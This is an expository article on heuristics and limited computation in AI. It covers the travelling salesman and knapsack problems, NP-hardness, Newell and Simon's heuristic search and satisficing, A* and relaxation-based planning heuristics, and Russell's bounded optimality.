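# Heuristics and limited computation in general-purpose AI

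## Why exact solutions are often too costly

A heuristic is a procedure that usually finds a usable answer with little computation, but does not guarantee that the answer is the best one or that it will find an answer at all. Delivery firms use heuristics to plan routes, and chess programs use them to choose moves. An exact solution is an answer proved to be correct, or the best possible, for the problem as stated. Heuristics matter to artificial intelligence because a general-purpose agent, which has to handle many kinds of task, often faces problems whose exact solution would take more computation than any machine has.

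The standard illustration is the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once, given the distance between each pair. The obvious method is to measure every tour and keep the shortest. With n cities there are (n−1)!/2 tours, because the other n−1 cities can follow the starting city in any order, and each tour has the same length as its reverse. Ten cities give 181,440 tours. Twenty give about 6 × 10¹⁶, which would take a computer roughly two years to measure at a billion tours a second. In *Exact TSP algorithm*, lecture notes for a course on graph algorithms, Eppstein (2024) guesses that the method becomes impractical at about 15 cities.

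Popular accounts often stop here, as if measuring every tour were the only way to be sure. It isn't. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published an exact method that does far less work. Suppose the salesman has left his starting city s, has visited some set of ten cities and now stands in one of them. He could have visited the other nine in 362,880 different orders, but the rest of his trip does not depend on which order he took, so the method can forget all of them except the shortest. It keeps one number, L[A, v], for each set of cities A and each city v in that set: the length of the shortest path that starts at s, covers all of A and ends at v. It fills in this table from small sets to large ones with the rule

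L[A, v] = the minimum, over every city u in A other than v, of L[A − v, u] + D[u, v],

where D[u, v] is the distance from u to v, and u is a candidate for the last stop before v. When the table is full, the method adds the leg home to each path that covers every city, and picks the smallest total.

Eppstein works through a case with four points, s, p, q and r, and the distances sp = 18, sq = 21, sr = 17, pq = 14, pr = 15 and qr = 29. A path that starts at s, covers p and r, and ends at q must reach q from either p or r. The path from s through r to p has length 32, and the step to q brings it to 46. The path from s through p to r has length 33, and the step to q brings it to 62. The table records the shorter length, 46. Returning from q to s adds 21, so the shortest tour has length 67.

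The table has about n·2ⁿ entries, and filling each one means comparing at most n previous stops. MathWorld's *Held-Karp Algorithm* therefore gives a running time on the order of n²·2ⁿ steps. At a billion tours or steps a second, the two methods compare as follows.

| Cities | Tours to measure | Time | Held–Karp steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | under a millisecond | 1 × 10⁵ | under a millisecond |
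| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years | 4 × 10⁸ | under half a second |
| 22 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 800 years | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 seconds |
| 60 | 7 × 10⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁶³ years | 4 × 10²¹ | 130,000 years |

A cleverer exact method cuts the time from two years to less than a second, but it also becomes impractical with somewhat more cities, because each extra city still more than doubles the work. Memory use grows almost as fast. For 60 cities, the table would hold about 7 × 10¹⁹ numbers.

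### What NP-hard means

Could an even cleverer method avoid this kind of growth entirely? Computer scientists consider an algorithm fast, in principle, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can decide. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast algorithm can check. "Is there a tour of at most 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP because anyone given such a tour can check its length by adding up the legs. Failing to find such a tour, however, does not prove that the answer is "no".

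A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and so are many problems in scheduling, packing and planning. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Most researchers believe that none exists, which is the same as believing that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P differs from NP at 96 per cent on 24 November 2026. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after OpenAI and Anthropic announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic NP-hard problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions, takes exponential time to solve. He raised it by a point when both companies released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.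 A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off, and that he also expected surprising new algorithms. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* treats the 3-SAT results more cautiously, as claims, and points out that they would not settle P versus NP either way. This is correct, because a running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still faster than every polynomial.

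A problem is intractable if the computation needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that large worst-case instances cannot be solved in practice. Calling an NP-hard problem intractable assumes that P differs from NP and describes only the problem's worst cases.

### Hard in the worst case, often solved in practice

Newcomers tend to underestimate the second qualification. William Cook of the University of Waterloo and three colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no other order would save even one second of the estimated walking time. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives the number of possible tours as roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The same page disputes a *Washington Post* claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. As the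 table above shows, a figure of that size is about right for measuring every tour but billions of times too high for Held–Karp.

Cook's team instead started from an easier problem in which each link between two stops gets a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers on the links at any stop must add up to two. A solution to this problem can use a fraction of a link, which a real tour can't. But every real tour obeys the same rules, so no tour can be shorter than the best fractional solution. The program then adds more rules that all tours satisfy, and each one raises this lower bound. When progress stalls, the program splits the problem into tours that use a certain link and tours that don't, and repeats the process on each half. Once the lower bound reaches the length of a tour already found, that tour is optimal.

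A heuristic produced the tour already in hand. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* records that Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading heuristic program for the problem, had a tour about 0.09 per cent longer than the optimum within an hour of receiving the data. The next day he had the optimum, though nobody could yet know it was optimal. Proving it took the rest of a three-month computation and very roughly 44 years of processor time. Heuristics also helped with the proof, since starting with a good tour let the program discard every branch that could not contain a shorter one. The researchers guided the largest computations by hand, changing tactics as the gap closed.

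Size is a poor guide to difficulty here. The University of Waterloo's *100 stars* reports that a tour of 100 stars, including the proof that it was the shortest, took under half a second on a desktop computer. A tour of 109,399 stars took 127.7 days of processor time, according to the University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*, while a tour of only 49,687 British pubs had taken about 250 years of processor time. Cook's team wonder whether they were lucky with the Korean bars, and they cannot run enough trials to find out. Eppstein tells his students that typical instances are much easier than the worst case, that the methods which exploit this have no guaranteed running time, and that closing the gap between theory and practice is a big open problem. If P differs from NP, NP-hardness rules out a single fast method that is exact on all instances, but it does not establish that a given agent will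 fail on the instances it meets. An agent with seconds to decide, and no team of specialists to adjust the search, has to accept a solution not proven optimal much sooner than Cook did.

### Heuristics and guarantees

The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. It is also NP-hard, though it becomes hard only when the numbers get very large. In a small example, a bag holds a weight of 10. One item weighs 6 and is worth 30, and two others weigh 5 and are worth 24 each. A natural heuristic takes the item with the best value per unit of weight first, then the next best that fits. The first item offers 5 per unit and the others 4.8, so the heuristic packs the first, has room for only 4 more, and stops with a value of 30. The best choice is the other two items, which are worth 48 together.

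Computer scientists call this heuristic greedy because it takes whatever looks best at each step and never revises a choice. It can do much worse than 30 out of 48. For example, a bag might hold a weight of 100, and the only items might be one of weight 1 and value 2 and another of weight 100 and value 100. The heuristic packs the small item first, so the large one no longer fits, and the total value is 2 instead of 100.

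A simple repair is to compare the greedy method's result with the most valuable single item and keep the better of the two. The result is always worth at least half the optimum, provided each item fits in the bag by itself. To see why, suppose the greedy method stops at the first item that does not fit. If a slice of that item could fill the remaining space, the bag would be full of the most valuable material per unit of weight, and no selection of whole items could be worth more. The value already packed plus the value of the whole item is therefore at least the optimum (in the first example, 30 + 24 = 54, against 48). The larger of these two values is at least half their sum, and so at least half the optimum, and the final comparison never returns less than this larger value.

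With that proof, the procedure becomes an approximation algorithm, which is a fast method with a proven limit on how far its answer can fall short of the best on any instance. Nicos Christofides in 1976, and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently, found one for the travelling salesman problem. Its tours are never more than one and a half times as long as the shortest, provided that distances are the same in both directions and a direct leg is never longer than a detour. A plain heuristic has no such guarantee, but it may still do better. The simple rule of always going to the nearest unvisited point finds the tour of 67 on Eppstein's four points, though it gives no reason to believe that 67 is the shortest possible.

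Researchers can also prove how close a solution is to optimal after it has been found, one instance at a time. Eurasia Review reports that Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was at most 69 units too long, or less than 0.01 per cent. Proving the tour optimal took until May 2004, but the June result would have been enough for nearly any practical purpose. The same approach works for instances too large for a full proof. The University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* lists a tour of 1.33 billion stars that is within 0.4 per cent of the shortest possible length.

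### Computation, information and goals

In all these examples the agent has every fact it needs and a precise goal, and lacks only computation. Lacking information or a precise goal looks similar from outside. A delivery driver who doesn't know which road will close at noon lacks information that a faster computer can't supply. Someone who asks for "a good holiday" has not yet said what counts as good, and until they do, neither computation nor data can find the best trip.

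Limited computation can be an obstacle even when an agent has a clear goal and needs no new information, as when it checks its own beliefs for consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which checking only 140 logically independent beliefs means going through about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases. The entry calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.

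Too little computation, too little information and an unclear goal are problems with different remedies. An agent short of computation can search more efficiently or for longer, one short of information has to gather more, and one with an unclear goal has to ask for clarification. Most real tasks involve all three problems, and people arguing about heuristics go wrong when they treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

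Language models are the systems that come closest to general-purpose agents today. They are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they produce answers by making such predictions repeatedly. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually on problems whose answers a program can check, so that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer after it has been trained.

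Researchers draw different lessons about intelligence from the limits on exact computation. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, saw problem solving as search, which heuristics make feasible by steering it towards promising options. Simon added that an agent can stop at the first option that is good enough. Proponents of resource rationality, a later view, judge a heuristic by how well it balances decision quality against the computation it uses, so they consider the most intelligent agent to be the one that makes the best use of the computation it has. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer champions ecological rationality, the view that simple rules succeed when they fit the structure of the environment, and can beat elaborate calculation when information is scarce. Sceptics of all these views reply that a heuristic that works must contain knowledge of the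 problem from some source, such as evolution, training or a programmer, so using it only moves the hard work to that source.

If the sceptics are right, everything depends on whether anyone can find good heuristics with the computation available, and the theory of computation gives reasons for both doubt and hope. Researchers also disagree about whether trained models search at all or apply a great many learned rules, and whether reasoning models spend their test-time compute where it improves the answer. Some researchers expect an agent that settles for a good enough solution to be safer than one that optimises, while others doubt it. It is also an open question how many of the failures caused by shortcuts would go away with more computation.

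## Problem solving as search guided by heuristics

Cook and Helsgaun spent years of specialist work on a single problem, whereas Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted a method for solving any problem. From the mid-1950s they argued that search was that method. A search program needs a starting situation, a set of actions that change one situation into another, and a test that recognises a solution. Researchers call each situation a state. In chess a state is a position on the board, in algebra it is an equation, and for a delivery robot it is the locations of the robot and every parcel. The search procedure stays the same across tasks, and only the knowledge of where to look first has to change.

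Without knowledge of which actions are promising, search is impractical for all but small problems. If every state offers ten actions, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty actions. An agent that can rule out eight actions at each step has 2²⁰ sequences left, about a million, which a computer can go through in a moment. Newell and Simon's case for heuristics rests on reductions of this size.

### Stopping at good enough

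Simon came to the subject from economics, where theorists usually assumed that people know their options, can rank every outcome, and choose the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected that there was no evidence that people perform the computations this requires, or could, when a choice is at all complex.

Simon's alternative starts by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might decide that any price of $15,000 or more is satisfactory. The seller then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and takes the first one found. Simon called the dividing line the aspiration level, a term from psychology. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they aren't. In 1956 he named the procedure satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

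Simon himself raised the objection that a rational seller surely prefers $25,000 to $16,000. One of his replies was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A complete ranking of prices is little help when the seller can't compare the offers side by side.

Satisficing saves computation because the agent can stop at the first satisfactory option, without looking for others to compare it with. Simon tried to estimate the saving in chess. He expected about 10²⁴ legal variations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. By searching only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. He tried this on only two positions, so the figure is mainly illustrative. He also pointed out that the saving depends on chess players being able to recognise a good share of the winning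 positions as won when they see them.

### The General Problem Solver

An agent can use an aspiration level to decide when to stop searching, but not where to search next. Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw addressed that second problem in a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes the program. They kept its problem-solving methods separate from the facts about any particular problem, so that the same methods could work on many problems.

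The main technique in GPS is means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces it. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal, and the program applies the same technique to that. Suppose a robot in the kitchen has to bring in a ball from the hall. The difference is the ball's location. Carrying the ball to the kitchen would remove this difference, but the robot has to pick it up first, and to do that it has to be in the hall. It can go to the hall immediately, so it goes there, picks up the ball, returns and puts it down.

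Newell and Simon's favourite illustration was algebra. To solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 15, a program could try numbers one after another. Means-ends analysis instead compares the equation with the form a solution must have, with x alone on the left and a number on the right. The 2x on the right doesn't fit that form, so the program subtracts 2x from both sides to get 3x + 3 = 15. Subtracting 3 from both sides then gives 3x = 12, and dividing both sides by 3 gives x = 4. The program takes no wrong steps because it considers only actions that preserve the solution and chooses those that remove a difference.

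Few problems are this easy. In a sliding-tile puzzle, putting the last tiles in place usually requires moving tiles that are already in place, so a program that tries to reduce the visible differences at every step gets stuck. It then has to try other sequences of moves and backtrack from the bad ones, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

In their Turing Award lecture, printed in 1976, Newell and Simon turned two decades of such work into a general claim, the heuristic search hypothesis. They held that any system that works by manipulating symbols, whether a computer or a person, solves problems by generating candidate solutions and modifying them step by step until one passes the test for a solution. They argued that such a system must search heuristically because its computation is limited. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical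 generalisation that evidence could overturn.

Newell and Simon argued in their lecture that a searcher does better by detecting and using information about the problem, and that searching more does not make a system more intelligent. Chess programs of the time examined as many as a million branches, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred and played far better. If solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no searcher could do better than any other except by luck. Newell and Simon estimated that a chess master recognises about 50,000 patterns, and this recognition takes the place of search. Whether trained neural networks work in the same way is now disputed.

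Their judgement that brute-force search was an unpromising route to good chess has aged badly. They knew of nothing in theory that ruled it out, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining some 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge, so its victory hardly refutes the hypothesis, but it does show that a fast enough machine can search surprisingly unselectively and still play well.

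### How A* finds the cheapest path

Means-ends analysis does not guarantee a good solution. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A* (pronounced "A star"), a search method that uses a heuristic and still guarantees the best solution. In *When Optimal Is Just Not Good Enough*, Ruml places A* between Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 method, which searches outwards from the start without estimating the remaining distance to the goal, and later methods that accept solutions worse than the best by no more than a set limit.

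For every state n that it reaches, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost path found so far from the start to n, and h(n), the heuristic function, is a quickly computed estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n), estimates the total cost of a path from the start to the goal through n. A* keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet expanded, where expanding a state means generating every state that is one action away. It repeatedly takes the state with the lowest f from the list. If that state is a goal, A* stops and returns the path to it. Otherwise, it expands the state. When A* finds a lower-cost path to a state it has already reached, it lowers that state's g and, if necessary, puts the state back on the list.

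Suppose two routes lead from S to G. One goes through A, with length 1 from S to A and 5 from A to G. The other goes through B, with length 2 from S to B and 3 from B to G. The estimates of the remaining distance are h(A) = 1 and h(B) = 3, and h(G) is 0 because G is the goal.

| A* takes | It finds | States on the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S | A with f = 1 + 1, B with f = 2 + 3 | A (2), B (5) |
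| A | G with f = 6 + 0 | B (5), G (6) |
| B | a cheaper path to G, with f = 5 + 0 | G (5) |
| G | the goal, so it stops | |

After expanding A, the program already has a complete path of cost 6. It keeps searching instead of returning this path, because B has a lower f and a path through B might be cheaper. The path through B costs 5, so A* returns that one.

The guarantee depends on the estimates being admissible, meaning that h never exceeds the true remaining cost. The true costs here are 5 from A and 3 from B, so both estimates are admissible. Suppose A* were about to return a path of cost C although a path of lower cost C* existed. Some state n on the lower-cost path would still be on the list, with its g already correct. Since h(n) is no more than the true remaining cost, f(n) would be at most C*, which is less than C. But A* always takes the state with the lowest f, so it would have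 taken n before the goal. A single overestimate can break the guarantee. If h(B) were 5, B would have an f of 7, and A* would return the path of cost 6 without ever expanding B.

Weighted A* deliberately overestimates by using f(n) = g(n) + w·h(n), with a weight w greater than 1, so it favours states that seem close to the goal. With w = 2 in the same example, A has an f of 1 + 2 = 3 and B has an f of 2 + 6 = 8. The program expands S and A, finds G with an f of 6, and returns the path of cost 6 without expanding B. This path is not the best, but weighted A* never returns a path that costs more than w·C*, which is 10 here, because, by the same argument as before, some state on the best path is always on the list with an f of at most w·C*.

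### Estimates from easier problems

All this assumes that someone has supplied h. An expert can do that for a well-studied problem, but a general-purpose agent will meet problems that no expert has prepared for it. This tradition's most convincing answer is relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version, and using the cost of that solution as the estimate for the original.

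An estimate obtained this way is automatically admissible. Dropping constraints can add solutions but never removes any, so the best solution to the relaxed problem is at least as good as the best solution to the original. Cook's fractional tours gave a lower bound for the same reason.

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. A tile may move to a square if that square is adjacent and empty. If we drop the condition that the square must be empty, tiles can slide over one another, and each needs one move for every row and column it is away from its goal square. The total over all tiles is the Manhattan distance, a standard heuristic for these puzzles. If we also drop the condition that the square must be adjacent, a tile can jump straight to its goal square, and the estimate becomes the number of misplaced tiles, which is cruder. A program can produce both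 estimates by deleting conditions from the rules, without already having a method for solving the puzzle.

These estimates ignore how tiles obstruct one another. For example, if we lift tiles 1 and 2 out of a solved puzzle and swap them, the Manhattan distance is only 2, but no sequence of legal moves can solve the puzzle.

Relaxation is most fully developed in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding sequences of actions. A planning problem describes the world as a list of facts that are true or false. Each action has preconditions and can make some facts true and others false. A planner can relax any such problem by treating actions as if they never made facts false.

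Gripper is a standard test in which a robot with two hands carries balls from one room to another. In the real problem, a hand that picks up a ball is no longer free, and a robot that moves to the second room is no longer in the first. In the relaxed problem, both hands stay free whatever they hold, so the robot can pick up all n balls, move once and put them all down, which takes 2n + 1 actions. The real robot has to go back and forth with two balls at a time, which takes 3n − 1 actions when n is even. With 20 balls, the estimate is 41 actions and the real problem takes 59. The estimate is too low, as an admissible estimate may be, but it falls as the robot makes progress.

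Such accuracy is typical of this relaxation. Helmert and Mattmüller (2008), in *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, compared several automatic estimates with the true costs in standard test problems and found that the estimate from this relaxation usually stays proportional to the true cost. Computing that estimate exactly is NP-hard. The planner FF, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, instead finds a reasonable plan for the relaxed problem, not necessarily the shortest, and counts its actions. The count can be too high, so FF does not guarantee an optimal plan.

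A planner can also simplify a problem by tracking only some of the facts. In an example from Linköping University's *Pattern Database Heuristics* (2019), six blocks that a robot can stack have 7,057 reachable states, and ignoring most of the facts leaves 48. The planner can compute exact distances among these 48 states and use them as estimates for the full problem, but the estimates can be poor if it ignores facts that matter. Helmert and Mattmüller found that estimates from a single simplification can fall short of the true distance by an arbitrarily large factor, while sums of estimates from several compatible simplifications usually stay proportional to it.

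The planner derives its heuristic from the problem statement, which matters for a general-purpose agent because the same program works on new problems without any extra knowledge about balls or blocks. Programs can also learn heuristics from data or get them from a language model, but relaxation requires neither. It does require a formal description that lists every action and its effects, which most tasks outside a laboratory lack.

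### Where accurate estimates stop helping

There are limits to how much any estimate can help. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can decide using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. The class includes all of NP, and its complete problems are the hardest in it. Even a problem that is short to state can require a very long plan. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, so 64 discs take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves.

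It follows that a perfect heuristic cannot be cheap in general. The argument in Linköping University's *State Space Heuristics* (2017) is that an agent that knew the exact remaining cost from every state could walk straight to the goal, always stepping to a state on a cheapest path. If computing that cost were easy, planning would be too. (Strictly, this assumes that P differs from PSPACE, which almost every complexity theorist believes and nobody has proved.)

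*How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) showed that A* often does much worse with a nearly perfect heuristic than with a perfect one. Helmert and Röger considered an estimate that is always within a small constant of the true value, such as one action too low, however long the plan. For the many planning tasks whose optimal solution is NP-hard to find, computing such an estimate quickly would imply that P equals NP, so real planners are unlikely to have a heuristic this good. They counted the states that A* must expand before it can rule out a shorter plan. In Gripper the counts are as follows.

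| Balls | Actions in the shortest plan | Reachable states | Expanded if the estimate is 1 too low | Expanded if it is 3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 376,832 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

If the heuristic's estimate is off by one action, A* still has to expand half of all the reachable states. If it is off by three, A* has to expand practically all of them, so the heuristic saves almost no work.

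The reason is that Gripper has a vast number of equally short plans, since the robot can carry the balls in any order. With 16 balls, 32,768 different even-sized sets of balls might be in the second room at some stage of a shortest plan, and A* treats each set as a different state. Every state on a shortest plan has a true total cost of C*. If h is one too low, the state's f is C* − 1, and A* must expand the state before it can rule out a shorter plan through it. With a perfect h, all these states would have an f of C*, and A* could follow one plan to the end and ignore the others.

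Earlier theory had been more encouraging. In 1977 Ira Pohl proved that when the heuristic's error is constant, the number of states A* expands grows only in proportion to the length of the solution. But his proof assumed that there is a single goal and that no two paths lead to the same state. Under those conditions there is one correct path, and A* abandons a wrong turn after a few steps, once the extra cost exceeds the error in the estimate. Helmert and Röger point out that all the common planning benchmarks violate the assumption about paths.

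Helmert and Röger proved similar results for problems other than Gripper, including a lift that collects passengers from different floors and the task of moving one block from the top of a tower to the bottom. With 15 blocks and an error of one, A* already has to expand 103,071,652 states to solve the tower problem. When they measured these counts on competition problems, the growth was clearly exponential for Gripper and the lift problems, but the data for block stacking and parcel delivery were less conclusive.

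Ruml's (2022) tutorial, *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, sums up this work under the heading "Optimal Search is Provably Impractical". The theorems cover only algorithms that use nothing except admissible estimates and the expansion of states, so the heading can't be taken literally for every method.

A program that uses other information can avoid them. If it counts the balls in each place rather than naming each ball, Gripper with 16 balls has 96 states instead of ten million. Helmert and Röger note that exploiting this kind of symmetry solves Gripper tasks of any size quickly, but that there were still few clean, general ways to do so.

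Newell and Simon had seen the importance of such changes of representation. Their example was a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the board. Trying every arrangement would take almost forever. But the missing corners have the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon conceded that finding this argument may itself require a search, through possible representations instead of possible coverings, and that they knew very little about how to do it.

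Specialists can often find techniques that suit a single problem. Helmert and Röger cite a program for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, that solved 5 of 90 standard puzzles with basic heuristic search and 57 after its designers added techniques suited to the game. A general-purpose agent would have to find such techniques for itself.

### What giving up optimality buys back

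Most of the work in these examples goes into proving that no shorter plan exists, as it did with the Korean bars. An agent that doesn't need the proof may avoid nearly all of that work. Helmert and Röger report that two leading optimal planners solved at most 8 of the 20 standard Gripper tasks, and that plain breadth-first search solved the same 8 quickly. FF solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

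Weighted A* usually saves computation by favoring states that seem closer to the goal. In the Gripper example, with an estimate that is one action too low, every step along a shortest plan under ordinary A* raises g by one and lowers h by one, so f stays the same and thousands of half-finished plans tie. With a weight of 2, the same step raises g by one and lowers 2h by two, so f falls. The state furthest along a good plan then has the lowest f, and the search goes almost straight to the goal. Real estimates are less accurate than this, but a larger weight still usually makes the search faster.

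In Gripper, settling for a plan that may not be the shortest makes the plan only modestly longer. The largest of the 20 tasks has 42 balls, and its shortest plan has 125 actions. Even a robot that carried one ball at a time would finish in 167. To guarantee the shortest plan, ordinary A* with an estimate one action too low would have to expand about 2 × 10¹⁵ states.

Giving up optimality does not always help. For planning problems in general, finding any plan at all is PSPACE-complete, and so is finding the shortest one. Satisficing helps in domains like Gripper because solutions are plentiful and mistakes are easy to undo. In Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable, and a program that greedily moves towards whatever looks closest to the goal can easily make this mistake.

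How much solution quality to give up depends on what the agent needs. Ruml distinguishes greedy search, which follows the heuristic estimate alone, from bounded-suboptimal search, such as weighted A*, which keeps the solution's cost within a chosen factor of the optimum. Contract search must return its best solution by a deadline, and real-time search must commit to each action after a limited lookahead. An agent under time pressure may prefer contract or real-time search to a guarantee on solution cost.

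The time needed to find a solution counts against its value. Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, illustrate this with a general who needs a battle plan. One colonel can produce a brilliant and safe plan in three days, and another can produce a somewhat risky one in under three hours. If both plans were already finished, the general would take the first colonel's. But he has to choose between the colonels before either has started, and if the battle is tomorrow, the better plan would arrive too late to use.

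## Intelligence as the best use of limited computation

The general with two colonels must weigh how good each plan is likely to be against how long it will take. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good built this trade-off into the definition of rationality. An agent with what he called type I rationality takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An agent with type II rationality also maximises expected utility, but takes into account the time and effort of deliberating.

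Simon gave no general rule for setting the aspiration level in satisficing. Researchers who followed Good ask which way of thinking gives the best results after accounting for the computation it uses. On their view, intelligence is the best use of limited computation, and a heuristic is rational if no other method the agent could run would do better.

### What a computation is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A is worth 10. Option B is worth either 4 or 14, with equal chance, and the agent can find out which by computing. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that acts now takes A and gets 10. If it computes first, it takes B when B is worth 14 and A when B is worth 4, for an average of (14 + 10)/2 = 12. Computing raises the average by 2, so it is worthwhile if the time and other resources it uses are worth less than 2.

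The value of a computation is this expected improvement minus the loss from the resources it uses. If B were worth either 4 or 9 instead, the agent would choose A whatever it found, so the computation would be wasted however few resources it used. Metareasoning means deciding what to compute next and when to stop and act, and much of it is skipping calculations that can't change the decision.

The same comparison can set Simon's aspiration level. Suppose offers for a house are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each new offer costs $200. A seller who already has an offer of x thousand dollars gains, on average, (20 − x)²/20 thousand dollars by seeing one more. At an offer of $18,000 that gain is $200, the same as the cost of waiting, so the seller should accept anything above $18,000 and refuse anything below. If waiting cost $800, the right level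 would be $16,000.

The house seller is buying information, since the next offer depends on facts the seller doesn't have. An agent deciding whether to compute B's value, by contrast, may already know everything that determines it and simply not have worked it out. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it gives probability 1 to whatever follows logically from what the agent knows, including the answer to a sum. The course text *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of an agent that can turn left, turn right, or sit down to compute the expected utility of each turn and then take the better one. If sitting down takes time or effort, one of the two turns generally has a higher expected utility than computing, so the classical theory, taken literally, implies that the agent should not stop to apply it. To give computation a value, the agent has to treat the result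 of an unfinished calculation as uncertain and base the probabilities on something, such as records of how similar calculations came out.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald tested this idea on the board game Othello in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). Their program estimated the value of each possible search step and took the most valuable first. They played it against alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games, which looks ahead through the possible moves and skips lines that provably can't affect the choice. Their program beat alpha-beta soundly while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula for judging positions, so the advantage must have come from choosing better which positions to examine.

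To limit the computation the estimates needed, Russell and Wefald valued each step as if the program would have to move immediately afterwards. They showed in the same paper that this single-step assumption doesn't hold in general. For example, let A be worth 10 again, and let B's value be the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 6. Working out one part can't change the decision, because even if it is 6, B is worth only 9 on average. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore never starts calculating. But working out both parts reveals, a quarter of the time, that B is worth 12, which is an average gain of 0.5. If each calculation lowers the payoff by 0.1, the agent should do the first and go on to the second only if the first gives 6, which lowers the payoff by 0.15 on average. CogSci Summaries' notes on Russell and Wefald's 1991 book list a companion simplification called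 meta-greedy, under which the program compares single computations and ignores longer sequences.

### Four definitions of rationality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) considered four candidates for the standard a designer should aim for. A chess program running on an ordinary computer shows how they differ.

A perfectly rational program would make the move with the highest expected utility at every instant. No real program can do that, because time passes while it works out which move is best. The essay at Edge that recommends Russell's approach gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the way of a car, which is not very useful if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

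A program is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the choice that was right when it began computing. Most theoretical work in artificial intelligence had aimed at this. A chess program can meet this standard by searching every line to the end of the game, but, as Russell and Subramanian put it, the right move may arrive 10⁵⁰ times too late, long after the program has lost on time.

Metalevel rationality is their reading of Good's type II rationality. For each decision, the program carries out the best possible combination of computations and final move. This is a better target in principle, but finding the best combination also takes computation, often more than the chess problem itself. Metalevel rationality ignores this extra computation, just as perfect rationality ignores the computation needed to choose an action.

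Russell and Subramanian preferred the fourth candidate, bounded optimality, because it judges whole programs, and programs are what a designer actually controls. A bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all programs l that machine M can run.

Here "argmax" means the program that makes the value largest. **E** is the set of environments the agent may face, with their probabilities, and V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility that results when program l runs on machine M in those environments. V already accounts for all the drawbacks of thinking. If the program takes too long, the letter jams the sorting machine or the chess clock runs out, and the utility falls.

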